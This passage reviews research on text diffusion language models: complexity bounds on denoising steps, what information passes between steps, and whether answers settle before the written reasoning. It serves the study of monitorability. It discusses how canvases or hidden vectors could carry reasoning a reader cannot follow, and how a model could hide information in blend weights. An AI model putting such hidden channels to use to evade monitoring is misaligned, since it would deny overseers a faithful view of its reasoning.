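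| Number of denoising steps | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| Constant, however long the input | AC⁰, the same as one pass |
| Proportional to log N | AC¹, which includes keeping track of a changing state |
| Proportional to a power of log N | As the power grows, every problem that parallel work can greatly speed up |
| Proportional to a power of N | The same as a chain of thought whose length is a power of N |

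Suppose a model is given 1,024 successive shuffles of five cards and has to find the final order. A chain of thought can work through the shuffles one at a time, while a diffusion model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. Svete and Sabharwal prove that a masked diffusion model can solve problems of this sort in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and that a chain of thought can't solve them in that many steps, assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits. Other problems, such as linear programming, probably have no such shortcut. A diffusion model needs many steps for those too, and an autoregressive model solves them with less computation.

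The proofs rest on generous assumptions. The model stores each number with a fixed number of bits, but its vectors get wider as the input grows. Its position markers supply arithmetic facts, such as the results of division, that the network can't compute itself. A planner always picks the right positions to fill next, and a predictor always fills them correctly. The model can also revise tokens it has placed, though another theorem shows that a longer canvas can make up for lacking this ability. The theorems show that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them, and Svete and Sabharwal think this kind of planning would be hard for transformers to learn.

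In these models, only the tokens on the canvas carry information from one step to the next, so any intermediate result that a later step needs must be there in some form. The proof that a masked model can imitate a looped one whose vectors hold D numbers uses D canvas positions for each position in the original, because a token carries much less information than a vector. In principle, a canvas of ordinary tokens could therefore hold another network's internal state, and people could read every token without understanding any of it. Nothing suggests that LLaDA does this, but the construction shows why Sheffield and colleagues need their third condition as well as a ban on vectors.

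### Why a perfect denoiser gains nothing from more steps

Extra steps don't always add power. Svete and Sabharwal also prove that a masked model can't go beyond AC⁰ if it fills positions in random order and its prediction for every position is perfect from any partly filled canvas. Such a model would have to predict the final answer correctly from the question alone, which is possible only if the problem is easy enough for a single pass. Real samplers avoid this restriction by choosing which positions to fill, so they can start with the easy parts and fill in the answer after the working.

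A similar result holds for continuous diffusion. Liu (2025), in *Perfect diffusion is TC0*, considers a network that computes the score function, which gives the direction in which to move a noisy vector to make it more plausible. The result assumes that the network computes this function exactly for some distribution of data, that a single pass stays within TC⁰, and that the model gives the correct next token more often than any other by a fixed margin. The whole process then stays within TC⁰ even with infinitely many steps, because a fixed number of steps already brings the output close enough to the target and later steps only make small refinements.

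If the network doesn't have to match any score function, Liu shows that diffusion can simulate any computer program. Trained models lie between the two extremes, and Liu conjectures that a good but imperfect network is limited in much the same way as a perfect one. The theorem covers only generating one token at a time, in a vector space of fixed size, so it doesn't directly apply to a canvas that grows with the problem.

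Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, conclude much more broadly that diffusion models can't solve inherently serial problems however many steps they take. This is too strong a claim about all diffusion models, since the masked models that Svete and Sabharwal describe can imitate a chain of thought token by token. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) is more favourable to designs that use vectors. It argues that continuous diffusion, alone or combined with discrete diffusion, can reach TC¹, where depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. This claim is compatible with the theorem about perfect denoisers as long as the networks don't compute an exact score.

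Together these results suggest that more steps help when a model can't yet predict the answer but can recognise an easier piece of the problem to do first. DiffusionGemma's sampler favours the positions where the model is most certain, which is the right kind of rule for finding easier pieces, but none of the theorems shows how much serial reasoning the trained model does in its 12 to 16 steps.

### How many steps a correct text needs

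Parallel writing can also fail on problems that need little serial computation. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text that is fluent token by token from text with no errors. Its theorems assume that a masked model's predicted probabilities are close to the true ones at every position in every partly masked text.

The fluency result covers languages in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. Fluency is measured by perplexity, a standard measure of how predictable each token is. With a suitable masking schedule, a model can come close to the best possible perplexity in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the length of the text. Getting within a margin proportional to ε takes on the order of (n − 1)/εⁿ steps, provided the text is long enough.

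The proof for complete correctness uses hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from token to token and determines which tokens can appear. For at least one such language, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, the number of steps needed to write reliably grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. There is a constant C such that a model taking C × L steps to write L tokens produces an impossible sequence more than half the time, whatever the masking schedule.

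In Feng and colleagues' experiments on artificial languages, with texts of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models matched an autoregressive model's perplexity in about 64 steps. The autoregressive model produced no faulty sequences, and the diffusion models didn't match that even with 2,048 steps. Feng and colleagues also tested a diffusion model of 1.1 billion parameters on GSM8K, where its answers averaged about 30 tokens. Accuracy fell sharply once the number of steps dropped below the answer's length in tokens.

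The second theorem proves that a hard language exists, but not that mathematics or English is equally hard. It also assumes that the model keeps the true probabilities. In the earlier "New York" and "Mexico City" example, a model that always chooses "New York" can place both words at once without ever writing "New City", but it also never mentions Mexico City. DiffusionGemma's second training stage made its predictions more certain, which may be part of the reason it can write so many tokens per pass and still solve hard problems. The theorem also doesn't cover models that, like DiffusionGemma, start from random tokens or revise tokens they have accepted.

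When correct text needs more steps, generation is slower. The extra steps also lengthen the opaque path in a model whose states people can't read, but in LLaDA each one leaves another draft of readable tokens.

### What a depth figure leaves out

Opaque serial depth works well for detecting changes that let a model do more sequential computation between readable states. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a masked model that repeats its middle layers several times within each denoising step before it commits any tokens. Every draft could be as readable as LLaDA's, but the model's opaque serial depth would rise with the number of loops.

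NLS depth is less good at showing whether the work amounts to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model, has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalization routines. Each routine adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200, but handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition, since nobody thinks the model could plan anything in those routines.

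Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. The ratio of 1.1 means the longest chain of operations is about the same length in DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. But someone reading consecutive DiffusionGemma drafts has to account for changes across the whole canvas at once, rather than the one token that Gemma 4 adds to its chain of thought at each step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't account for whether the text explains how the model got from one state to the next. A text diffusion model could therefore match an autoregressive model's depth and still explain much less.

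In the sum about Tom's pens, for example, the opaque depth is the depth of a single pass. Anyone can read the third draft, but it doesn't show how the model got to 17.

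## What information passes from one denoising step to the next

In the sum about Tom's pens, the network predicted the missing 12 on the third step, but the sampler discarded the prediction, so the next pass had to compute it again. A different design would have kept the prediction in some form. Diffusion models differ a good deal in what they keep between steps and in how easily people can read it.

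### What survives a step

Masked diffusion passes the least information from one step to the next. On each pass, the network computes a long vector for every position and converts it into probabilities, but only the few tokens that the sampler places carry over to the next pass. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) points out that a position is either fully visible or fully masked.

Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*, call this loss the "sampling wall". Suppose only two tokens are possible at a position, and the network gives the second a probability of either 51 percent or 80 percent. If the sampler picks the second token, the next step receives the same token in both cases, without any information about whether the choice was a near tie or a clear preference.

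Discarded predictions can still affect which tokens are placed in the same pass. The network processes all the blanks together, so what it computes for one blank can influence the token it places at another. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares this process to unwritten reasoning. An unplaced 12 could have helped produce the 17 in this way, but it is discarded when the pass ends.

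Continuous diffusion passes a noisy vector for each position to the next step. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* proves that, with the same network, a continuous model can pass through a strictly larger range of states than a discrete one, because a canvas of tokens can hold only finitely many combinations, while vectors can vary continuously. The proof does not show that a trained model uses the additional states.

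At each step, even continuous diffusion discards what the network computed in its inner layers, as masked diffusion does. Dieleman notes in *Continuous diffusion language models* that the next step normally depends only on the current canvas, so the model has no hidden memory. Latent-augmented designs add such a memory by passing vectors along with the tokens.

### How many bits fit on a canvas

DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, according to NVIDIA, which is 2 to the power of 18. Specifying one token therefore takes 18 bits, and from one step to the next a canvas of tokens can carry at most

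256 × 18 = 4,608 bits

An autoregressive model with the same vocabulary sends 18 bits from the top of the network back to the bottom on each pass. It also stores vectors for all the earlier tokens, but these don't carry results from higher layers to lower ones. For a 256-token text, the 18 bits per pass add up to 4,608 bits, while a diffusion model can pass on that many at every step.

In practice, the tokens carry much less information. If a masked model places one token on a 256-position canvas, it adds at most 18 bits for the token and 8 for the choice of position. In DiffusionGemma, the random tokens at unaccepted positions carry no information about the previous pass. If the sampler accepts 50 positions, the accepted tokens carry at most 900 bits.

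Vectors are far larger. DiffusionGemma passes on one per position, so the comparison is with a matrix of 256 vectors. If each vector held 2,000 numbers and each number took 16 bits, the matrix would take up

256 × 2,000 × 16 = 8,192,000 bits

or about 1,800 times as much as the tokens. These figures describe the size of the container. A model trained to fill it with guesses about words may use only a tiny part, and finding out how much takes experiments.

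### Feeding the last prediction back in

The simplest way to pass more information between steps is self-conditioning, which Chen, Zhang and Hinton introduced in 2022. It gives the model its previous prediction as an extra input, so the model can improve on that prediction. Otherwise, the model starts each step from the canvas alone, even if its previous prediction was nearly right.

Training usually works like this:

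1. The network predicts the clean text from a damaged passage, with the extra input set to zero.
2. The program feeds that prediction back in, and the network predicts again from the same damaged passage.
3. Only the second prediction counts towards the loss, and training doesn't adjust the weights through the first.

For the remaining training examples, the extra input stays at zero, so the model also learns to work without it. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) reports that several models use the second pass half the time. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) uses it for a quarter of examples. When the model generates text, the first step gets zeros and each later step gets the prediction from the step before. The model has already computed that prediction, so self-conditioning adds no passes during generation.

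*PreDiff-LM* (2026) describes a masked model that converts its previous probabilities into a vector and adds it to the input. Removing this feedback raised the model's perplexity from 69.0 to 214.0 in a test at a 50 percent masking rate (lower is better). *PreDiff-LM* attributes the benefit to the previous prediction, which gives each position rough information about what its neighbours will be. The previous prediction doesn't help with an exact tie. If "New York" and "Mexico City" are equally likely, it gives both words at each position the same weight, and the sampler can still write "New City".

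Nearly all continuous text models use self-conditioning, but Dieleman says it is still unclear why it works so well for language when it has helped much less with images and sound. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* cites a proposal by Shabalin and colleagues that self-conditioning keeps the vectors from drifting away from real words. Dieleman describes another proposal, by Yoo and colleagues, that self-conditioning approximates a nested loop in which the model would refine its prediction repeatedly at each noise level before moving to the next. If that account is right, self-conditioning lets a model spread one longer calculation over many steps, which is what people worried about hidden reasoning have in mind.

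Developers can also add self-conditioning to an existing model by training it further. *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes always using the second pass in this training, rather than half the time, because the model can already predict without self-conditioning.

### Hidden vectors beside the tokens

Jo and colleagues pass on something closer to the network's internal state. In their method, called Loopholing, the vector that the network computes at each position just before it calculates probabilities goes directly to the next step. The calculation is

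input = embedding of the current token + normalized vector from the last step

new vector = network(input)

prediction = softmax(output layer(new vector))

where softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. The sampler draws tokens from the prediction as usual, and the new vector bypasses it. Jo and colleagues could have passed on the probabilities, but with a large vocabulary these take up far more space than the vector.

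Loopholing was designed to fix two faults. In a masked model, many steps leave the text unchanged, so the next pass repeats the same work. An unlikely token drawn by chance can also make later predictions swing back and forth. With Loopholing, the predictions changed more in the first half of denoising and less in the second, as we would expect if the model explored early and then settled.

Zheng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling*, describe CADD, which keeps a noisy vector at each blank instead of leaving it empty. In training, this vector is the missing token's embedding with noise added, so it still carries information about the token when the noise is light. To generate text, the model starts with blanks and pure noise. At each step it fills some blanks and moves the vectors at the others towards its current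 guess. That guess can be the embedding of the single most likely token, which Zheng and colleagues use in their main experiments, or an average of embeddings weighted by probability, which gives more varied text.

*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* runs two diffusion processes at once, one on tokens and one on vectors. A single network reads and updates both. In the main language experiments, the vectors come from Qwen3-Embedding, a separate model that represents each word in its context. The tokens make it easier to turn the result back into text, and the vectors preserve uncertainty and computation from earlier steps.

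The table shows how much the second channel adds to the percentage of problems solved. CCDD is the method from *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion*, and 3-SAT is a set of logic puzzles.

| Method and size | Test | Tokens only | Tokens and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopholing, 6M | Countdown, 4 numbers | 45.0 | 56.3 |
| Loopholing, 85M | Countdown, 4 numbers | 86.5 | 94.4 |
| Loopholing, 85M | Countdown, 5 numbers | 35.7 | 41.3 |
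| Loopholing, 85M | Game of 24 | 47.0 | 63.0 |
| CADD, 7–8B | HumanEval | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| CADD, 7–8B | BigCodeBench, hard set | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| CCDD, 6M | Countdown | 52.0 (20 steps) | 73.7 (3 steps) |
| CCDD, 6M | 3-SAT | 87.0 (20 steps) | 91.9 (2 steps) |

The CADD rows are probably the best evidence that the gain carries over to larger models. Zheng and colleagues compared CADD with DiffuCoder, a masked model built from the same autoregressive model, and trained both on 65 billion tokens with the same settings. CADD has no more parameters than a masked model and, in a separate test with smaller models, took the same time to generate text.

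Jo and colleagues reject Countdown solutions that use numbers the puzzle didn't supply, so they report lower scores for MGDM, the tokens-only model, than its developers did. Under this stricter marking, MGDM with 6 million parameters scored 5.9 percent on five-number puzzles. Yu and colleagues reported a similarly low score, possibly for the same reason.

On Countdown, a looped transformer that passes vectors but no tokens between rounds scored 68.2 percent with three loops. That is about 16 points above the masked model, compared with 22 points for CCDD. Most of CCDD's gain on this task therefore seems to come from carrying vectors rather than from combining them with tokens. CCDD and the looped transformer also both replace 20 rounds of readable drafts with two or three rounds of vectors.

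Gains in fluency are harder to judge. Loopholing cut the perplexity of a masked model's text, as measured by GPT-2, from 108.9 to 49.1. Dieleman warns that this measure is easy to game, since a model can improve its score by writing less varied text. Jo and colleagues checked for this and found that variety remained stable.

Another of their experiments is directly relevant to hidden computation. They generated text in 1,024 steps, but every k steps they replaced the hidden vector with a fresh one computed from the current canvas alone. The text got better as k increased, so the vector must have accumulated useful information over many steps that the model couldn't fully recover from the tokens. The test measured fluency, so it doesn't show that the vector held steps of reasoning.

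### Memory trained for later steps

Training can teach a model to use its own vectors without teaching it to produce useful ones. Loopholing, like ordinary self-conditioning, runs two passes during training but adjusts the weights only through the second, so training doesn't directly reward producing information in the first pass that the second can use. Jo and colleagues suggest that training over several steps might help, though their method already takes about 30 percent longer to train than a standard model.

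Two methods from 2026 do this. *MetaState* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a small memory to LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B and leaves the original weights unchanged. The memory has a fixed number of slots, however long the text is. After each pass, one added module reads the network's final layer into the slots, a second controls how much of the old contents to overwrite, and a third adds the result to the next step's input. Training reveals the correct text in batches over several steps and uses the loss at later steps to adjust what earlier steps write to memory.

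The modules add about 0.6 percent more parameters and raised maths and programming scores by 4.5 points on average. Xia and colleagues compare the modified models with the originals, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar method with a separate channel for each token. On programming tasks, it beat ordinary fine-tuning of the same model and cut the delay in generating text by up to 32 percent, which is better evidence that the channel itself helps.

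These methods are more worrying for transparency than self-conditioning is, because their training directly rewards early steps for producing vectors that help later steps, whether or not those vectors resemble words. This removes the main reason Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for expecting drafts to stay readable.

Other successors pass on information that is closer to words. *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026) replaces each blank with a probability distribution over tokens, which gradually sharpens. *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a fixed rule with no learned parameters to summarize what each position has held on earlier steps, and gives the network that summary.

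The main designs compare as follows:

| Model | Text passed on | Vectors passed on | Relation of the vectors to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Tokens and blanks | None | None |
| Diffusion-LM | None until the end | A noisy embedding at each position | Nearest word, clearer as the noise falls |
| CADD | Tokens and blanks | A noisy embedding at each blank | Nearest word, clearer as the noise falls |
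| DiffusionGemma | Tokens, many of them random | A blend of embeddings at each position | Weighted average of candidate words |
| Loopholing | Tokens, with blanks in its masked versions | A final-layer vector at each position | The output layer turns it into word probabilities |
| MetaState | Tokens and blanks | A fixed set of memory slots | No direct relation |

### DiffusionGemma's blends

DiffusionGemma's vectors are easier to read than Loopholing's or MetaState's because the model can build them only from words. Engels and colleagues give the formula as

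S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W

Here ℓ is the network's raw score for every token at every position, τ is the temperature and W is the table of token embeddings. At each position, the result is an average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by probability. If the network gives "12" a probability of 70 percent, "17" 20 percent and "5" 5 percent, the vector is

0.70 × e(12) + 0.20 × e(17) + 0.05 × e(5) + a small remainder

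where e(12) is the embedding of "12". On the next step, a small added network transforms this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of whatever token is on the canvas. On the first step, the vector is zero.

Because the sampler draws its tokens from the same probabilities that make up the blend, the model can't give a word much weight in the vector without also making the sampler more likely to write it. Extra candidates also make a position harder for the sampler to accept. If a second token has a probability of even 3 percent, the position's entropy is at least 0.135, which is above the limit of 0.1 for a whole step. The sampler can therefore accept at most one such position per step.

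The blend therefore adds little to the token already on the canvas at nearly every position the sampler accepts. It adds most at unsettled positions, where the canvas holds only a random token and the blend carries the model's actual guess. In Tom's sum, the blend would have kept the 12 at such a position.

### Cutting the blends down to a few words

Engels and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma needs more than these recognisable guesses. At every position and step, they kept only the most likely tokens in the blend and erased the differences among the rest. One version kept the eight most likely tokens, and another kept every token with a probability of at least 0.03.

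The retained tokens keep their probabilities, and the program divides the remaining probability equally among all the other tokens. In the example above, a threshold of 0.03 would keep "12", "17" and "5" at 70, 20 and 5 percent, and spread the remaining 5 percent over 262,141 tokens. That part of the vector then points in almost the same direction whatever the model had computed, so it can carry almost no information to the next step.

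They ran the altered model on programming problems, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with thinking turned on. With either limit, it scored as well as the unaltered model. Stricter limits tended to lower the scores. Engels and colleagues note that an even spread over unlikely tokens is unfamiliar input for the model, so the test may exaggerate how much the erased information matters. That would make the matching scores at the two milder limits even more convincing.

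A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning?*, reports that the performance loss under stricter limits was largely an artifact of the sampler, and that the model can perform well with only the top token at each position.

A canvas of eight-token blends can carry about 15 times as much information as a canvas with one token per position. Specifying eight tokens takes up to 144 bits, and if each of their weights takes another 16, a full canvas of blends can carry about 70,000 bits. This is less than 1 percent of the 8 million in the earlier example, but a canvas with one token per position can hold at most 4,608 bits. The follow-up therefore comes much closer to showing that DiffusionGemma could do its work with a readable draft alone.

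### Which words survive

The blends might consist of a few tokens and still make no sense to a reader. Engels and colleagues therefore checked what the surviving tokens were. They had DiffusionGemma answer 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, writing up to four canvases for each. They turned off early stopping so that every canvas ran for all 48 steps. They then put each surviving token into the first of these categories that it fitted:

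1. It is the token that ends up at that position.
2. It ends up within ten positions of there.
3. It is similar in meaning to the token that ends up at that position.
4. It is similar in meaning to a token that ends up nearby.
5. It is none of these, and counts as uninterpretable.

"Similar" meant that the token was among the 50 nearest to the final one in the embeddings of Gemma 4 31B, a related model.

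With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85 percent of the tokens fell into the first four categories even on the first steps. Keeping the top eight gave a much worse result, especially late in the process, when the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are just the next in rank, all very unlikely. Engels and colleagues think these extra tokens are probably noise but can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 0.03 threshold supports their argument better than the top-eight rule because it both preserved the benchmark scores and left mostly recognisable words.

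The categories are broad, but not broad enough for chance to explain the result. A token can match the final token at any of 21 positions or any of the 50 neighbours of each, which allows at most 1,071 tokens, about 0.4 percent of the vocabulary. Tokens picked at random would therefore rarely count as recognisable. Common words and punctuation are an exception, since a comma, for example, is likely to appear within ten positions whatever the model was computing.

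The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation. The performance test used hard problems in maths, science and programming, while the study of the words used ordinary chat. The 85 percent figure therefore doesn't directly show what the blends contain on hard problems, where hidden calculation would be most useful.

### Weights, averages and unexpected uses

The retained tokens also keep their exact weights. Two blends of "12" and "17" that give "12" weights of 0.700 and 0.703 look the same to a reader, but the network receives different vectors. A model could in principle store information in such small differences. Rounding the weights, or giving every retained token the same weight, would test for this. The follow-up's result with a single token makes it unlikely that most of DiffusionGemma's performance depends on the balance between candidates.

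An average score can hide rare problems for which the model needs the erased part of the vectors, and those problems could be the ones that matter for a safety monitor. If the model needed it for 2 percent of problems, it would get four more questions wrong on a 200-question test, which is easy to miss among the ordinary differences between runs. Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as an open question, and the follow-up found a few rare cases.

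The model may also normally use the erased information, even if it scores just as well without it. If the vectors carried information for some purpose that didn't affect benchmark answers, erasing it wouldn't change the scores. Nothing suggests that DiffusionGemma has such a hidden purpose, but this kind of test couldn't detect one.

We can recognise a word without knowing what the model uses it for. A number can appear at an unsettled position, contribute to a calculation and be absent from the finished text. The categories depend on whether a token resembles the final text, so such a number might count as uninterpretable. A familiar word would count as a guess even if the network used it as a signal for something else.

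To read the blends, Engels and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that translates a vector into the tokens it makes most likely. They struggled to make it work on the network's intermediate layers, so it shows what one step passes to the next but not how the next step uses it. Activation patching, which they recommend for future work, might show this. Researchers replace part of the state at one step and see what changes later. In Tom's sum, they could change only the "12" in the blend, replacing it with "13". If the answer changed from 17 to 18, the model would be using the candidate as an ordinary number. If the answer stayed the same and some unrelated part of the text changed, the model would be using the word for a purpose that its meaning doesn't reveal.

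## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

In the sum about Tom's pens, the canvas held the answer 17 while the 12 it depends on was still blank. If diffusion models usually work this way, the reasoning that people read may be a justification the model wrote once it had its answer. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaDA 8B had the right answer by the halfway point in up to 97 percent of school arithmetic problems and 99 percent of multiple-choice questions, a pattern the paper calls early answer convergence. The 97 percent comes from an unusual way of running the model, and with more typical settings the figure was 24 percent.

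### What the 97 percent measures

Li and colleagues recorded LLaDA's top prediction for each position at every step, including positions that were still blank, and noted the first step at which the predictions in the answer region matched the correct answer. They counted only runs that ended with the right answer. On GSM8K, with a 256-token response, the correct answer had appeared in this percentage of those runs:

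| Which predictions the sampler keeps | "Answer:" added | By a quarter of the steps | By half the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident, in blocks of 32 | No | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| Most confident, in blocks of 32 | Yes | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| Random, whole canvas | No | 88.5 | 97.2 |
| Random, whole canvas | Yes | 94.6 | – |

In one problem plotted in detail, predictions for the reasoning changed often before the sampler fixed them, while the answer changed rarely and settled earlier. In another run, the model had to find the total number of bolts in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Halfway through, it had already filled in the final answer, 3, but the working, 2 / 2 = 1, was still blank.

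Random remasking by itself accounts for some of the early matches. Halfway through, the sampler has filled half the canvas without regard to confidence, so a one-token answer has a 50% chance of being in place regardless of what the model has worked out. LLaDA can't change a placed token, so if that answer was wrong, the run ended wrong and wasn't counted. The solution may also state the answer several times, and once one copy is in place, the model only has to repeat it. The finished text about the robe gives the total three times, and the chance that random filling has placed at least one of those copies by halfway is 7 in 8.

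With the usual rule, the sampler finishes each block of 32 tokens before starting the next, so it generally reaches the answer last. The two sets of runs therefore differ in block length as well as in remasking, and the gap between 24 and 97 percent doesn't isolate the effect of either. The 24 percent could also overstate how often the answer comes before the reasoning, because when a solution is short, the sampler spends the remaining steps on padding, and the reasoning may be complete by the halfway point.

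The suffix fixes the answer's position. Before generation starts, the program places "Answer:" near the end of the canvas, followed by blanks for the result. Without the suffix, the model also has to predict how long its reasoning will be, and the right number in the wrong position doesn't count as a match. The figures without the suffix may therefore understate how early the model reaches the correct answer.

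But adding the suffix is also close to prompting for a direct answer, and LLaDA can answer many of these problems directly. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA on 247 GSM8K questions. It got 45.7 percent right when prompted for only the answer, and 77.7 percent when allowed to write out its reasoning. If it can also solve the directly answered problems with reasoning, about 59 percent of the problems it solves don't need any written working. With the suffix, the correct answer had appeared by a quarter of the steps in 59.7 percent of runs. The set-ups differ, so the close match may be a coincidence, but easy problems could explain much of the early convergence.

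They could explain even more of it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In *Just on Time*, Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026) limited LLaDA to three tokens per question, and it scored 67.3 percent. When Li and colleagues let it reason step by step, it scored 54.1 percent, though answers in the wrong format may account for some of the difference. A model that does this well without reasoning will have most of its answers early.

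A first match can also be luck. If the top prediction jumped at random among four answer letters, it would hit the right one at least once in five tries 76 percent of the time. A match also doesn't mean the answer has settled. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) reports that on many questions the right answer appeared at an intermediate step and the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Li and colleagues left such runs out of their count because the final answer was wrong. They looked at wrong answers separately and found that the last change usually came in the final fifth of the steps. Early settling seems to be typical of questions the model finds easy.

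### What early stopping saves

Li and colleagues' method, Prophet, uses early convergence to speed up generation. It measures the gap between the network's raw scores for the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer region, then averages the gaps across positions. Once the average passes a threshold, Prophet fills every remaining blank with the current top prediction and stops. On GSM8K the threshold is 8.0 for the first third of the steps, 5.0 for the second and 3.5 for the last. A gap of 8.0 makes the leading token about 3,000 times as likely as the runner-up, and a gap of 3.5 makes it 33 times as likely.

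With LLaDA on GSM8K, Prophet stopped after about 160 of 256 steps, a saving of 38 percent, and scored 77.9 percent, compared with 77.1 for the full run. The speedup was largest on Sudoku with Dream, at 3.4 times, and smallest on HumanEval's programming problems with LLaDA, at 1.2 times. When Prophet stops, the model has already settled on the answer, and it fills in any remaining reasoning all at once. Li and colleagues say this text may contain some noise, though they saw no significant loss of fluency.

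Kohut and colleagues got much worse results when they ran Prophet themselves. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.1 to 68.6 percent with Dream and from 74.5 to 64.4 percent with LLaDA. Their thresholds were looser than the ones Li and colleagues list for this test, ending at 2.5 instead of 3.5, which may explain some of the loss. Even so, an answer that looks settled can evidently still change.

Their own method, JoT, decides separately for each token. It fixes a token once its probability is τ times that of the runner-up, and lowers τ near text that is already in place. They prove that if the model's probabilities are accurate and the right token is one of the top two, the chance that the runner-up ever catches up is at most

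2 / (1 + τ)

This is 2.2 percent for τ = 90, the value chosen for Dream. Dream then scored 78.8 percent on GSM8K in less than a fifth of the steps. In the errors that remained at high thresholds, the model had typically committed to one wrong token at a key step in the working, such as "× 2" where "/ 2" was correct. This suggests that the answer depended on the working, although a misunderstanding of the problem could have caused both the wrong token and the wrong answer.

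Early stopping can also work when the reasoning and the answer settle together. *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages confidence over the whole response instead of the answer region. Instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream ran about four times as fast and kept at least 99.8 percent of their average score. This shows that many denoising steps are unnecessary, but not that the answer settles before the reasoning.

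### Whether the model uses its written reasoning

To test whether writing the reasoning before the answer makes a difference, Yeom and colleagues let the sampler fill only positions within 16 places of the leftmost blank, so that the model had to work roughly from left to right. LLaDA's accuracy on 1,069 GSM8K questions rose from 76.9 to 82.5 percent, which suggests that the reasoning helps produce the answer.

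A run counts as "answer-first" if the sampler places the answer before the median token of the reasoning. When the sampler could place tokens in any order, 15.9 percent of the GSM8K runs were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share to 24.5 percent and slightly lowered accuracy. Generating from left to right corrected 59.5 percent of the errors in answer-first runs, but only 16.4 percent of the errors in other runs. Placing the answer early seems to have caused some of the model's errors.

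The size of the canvas mattered a great deal. With a 512-token canvas, 73.9 percent of LLaDA's runs on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were answer-first. The table shows the share of the reasoning that the sampler placed after the answer. The figures in brackets show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from working left to right.

| Model | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
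|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 80% (+9.3) | 77% (+8.1) | 2% (+0.4) |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 84% (+13.0) | 80% (+6.9) | 6% (+4.9) |
| Dream 7B | 2% (+3.2) | 2% (+2.4) | 1% (+5.3) |

*HiLo-RD* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on 155 cases in which a masked model got a problem wrong with 512 tokens and right with 1,024. With 512 tokens, the model's attention was concentrated near the end of the canvas, and the sampler finalized part of an answer there before the reasoning was complete. Delaying that step led to correct answers without extra space. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

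Dream rarely wrote its reasoning after the answer, possibly because it started from an autoregressive model's weights, though the three models differ in other ways too. Dream's small gains must have some other cause.

Yeom and colleagues also tested the effect of delaying only the answer. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions and gave the model 280 blanks for reasoning and one for the answer. Without a delay, LLaDA typically filled in the answer after about six of the 281 steps and was right 86.7 percent of the time. When they kept the answer blank until step 140, accuracy rose to 90.0 percent. When they delayed a reasoning token instead, accuracy was 87.5 percent. For Dream, delaying the answer raised accuracy from 55.3 to 69.7 percent, while delaying a reasoning token raised it to 55.8 percent.

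LLaDA evidently didn't need written reasoning for most of these questions, which were easier than usual because the wrong options came from unrelated problems. Dream gained much more from having text on the canvas before it answered. Both models answered far earlier in this format than they do in ordinary text, so the results may not apply there. Yeom and colleagues add that the answer may just be an unusually influential token, and that delaying other influential tokens would be a fairer comparison.

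An answer that appears after six steps may be more than a guess, because the network has already made six full passes over the canvas. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* suggests that the positions set aside for reasoning could help with the answer while they are still blank. The words that later fill those positions may or may not describe that computation accurately.

Answers to harder problems settled later in one controlled test. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) hid numbers in a long passage and asked for the result of a formula, with the answer written before the reasoning. Over 256 steps, LLaDA placed the answer on average at step 10 for X + Y + Z, step 63 for (X + Y) × Z and step 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. It solved only one of the 109 problems using the last formula, so a late answer may just reflect uncertainty. But on (X + Y) × Z, its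 predictions kept getting more accurate after it had found the hidden numbers, as we would expect if it was still working out the result.

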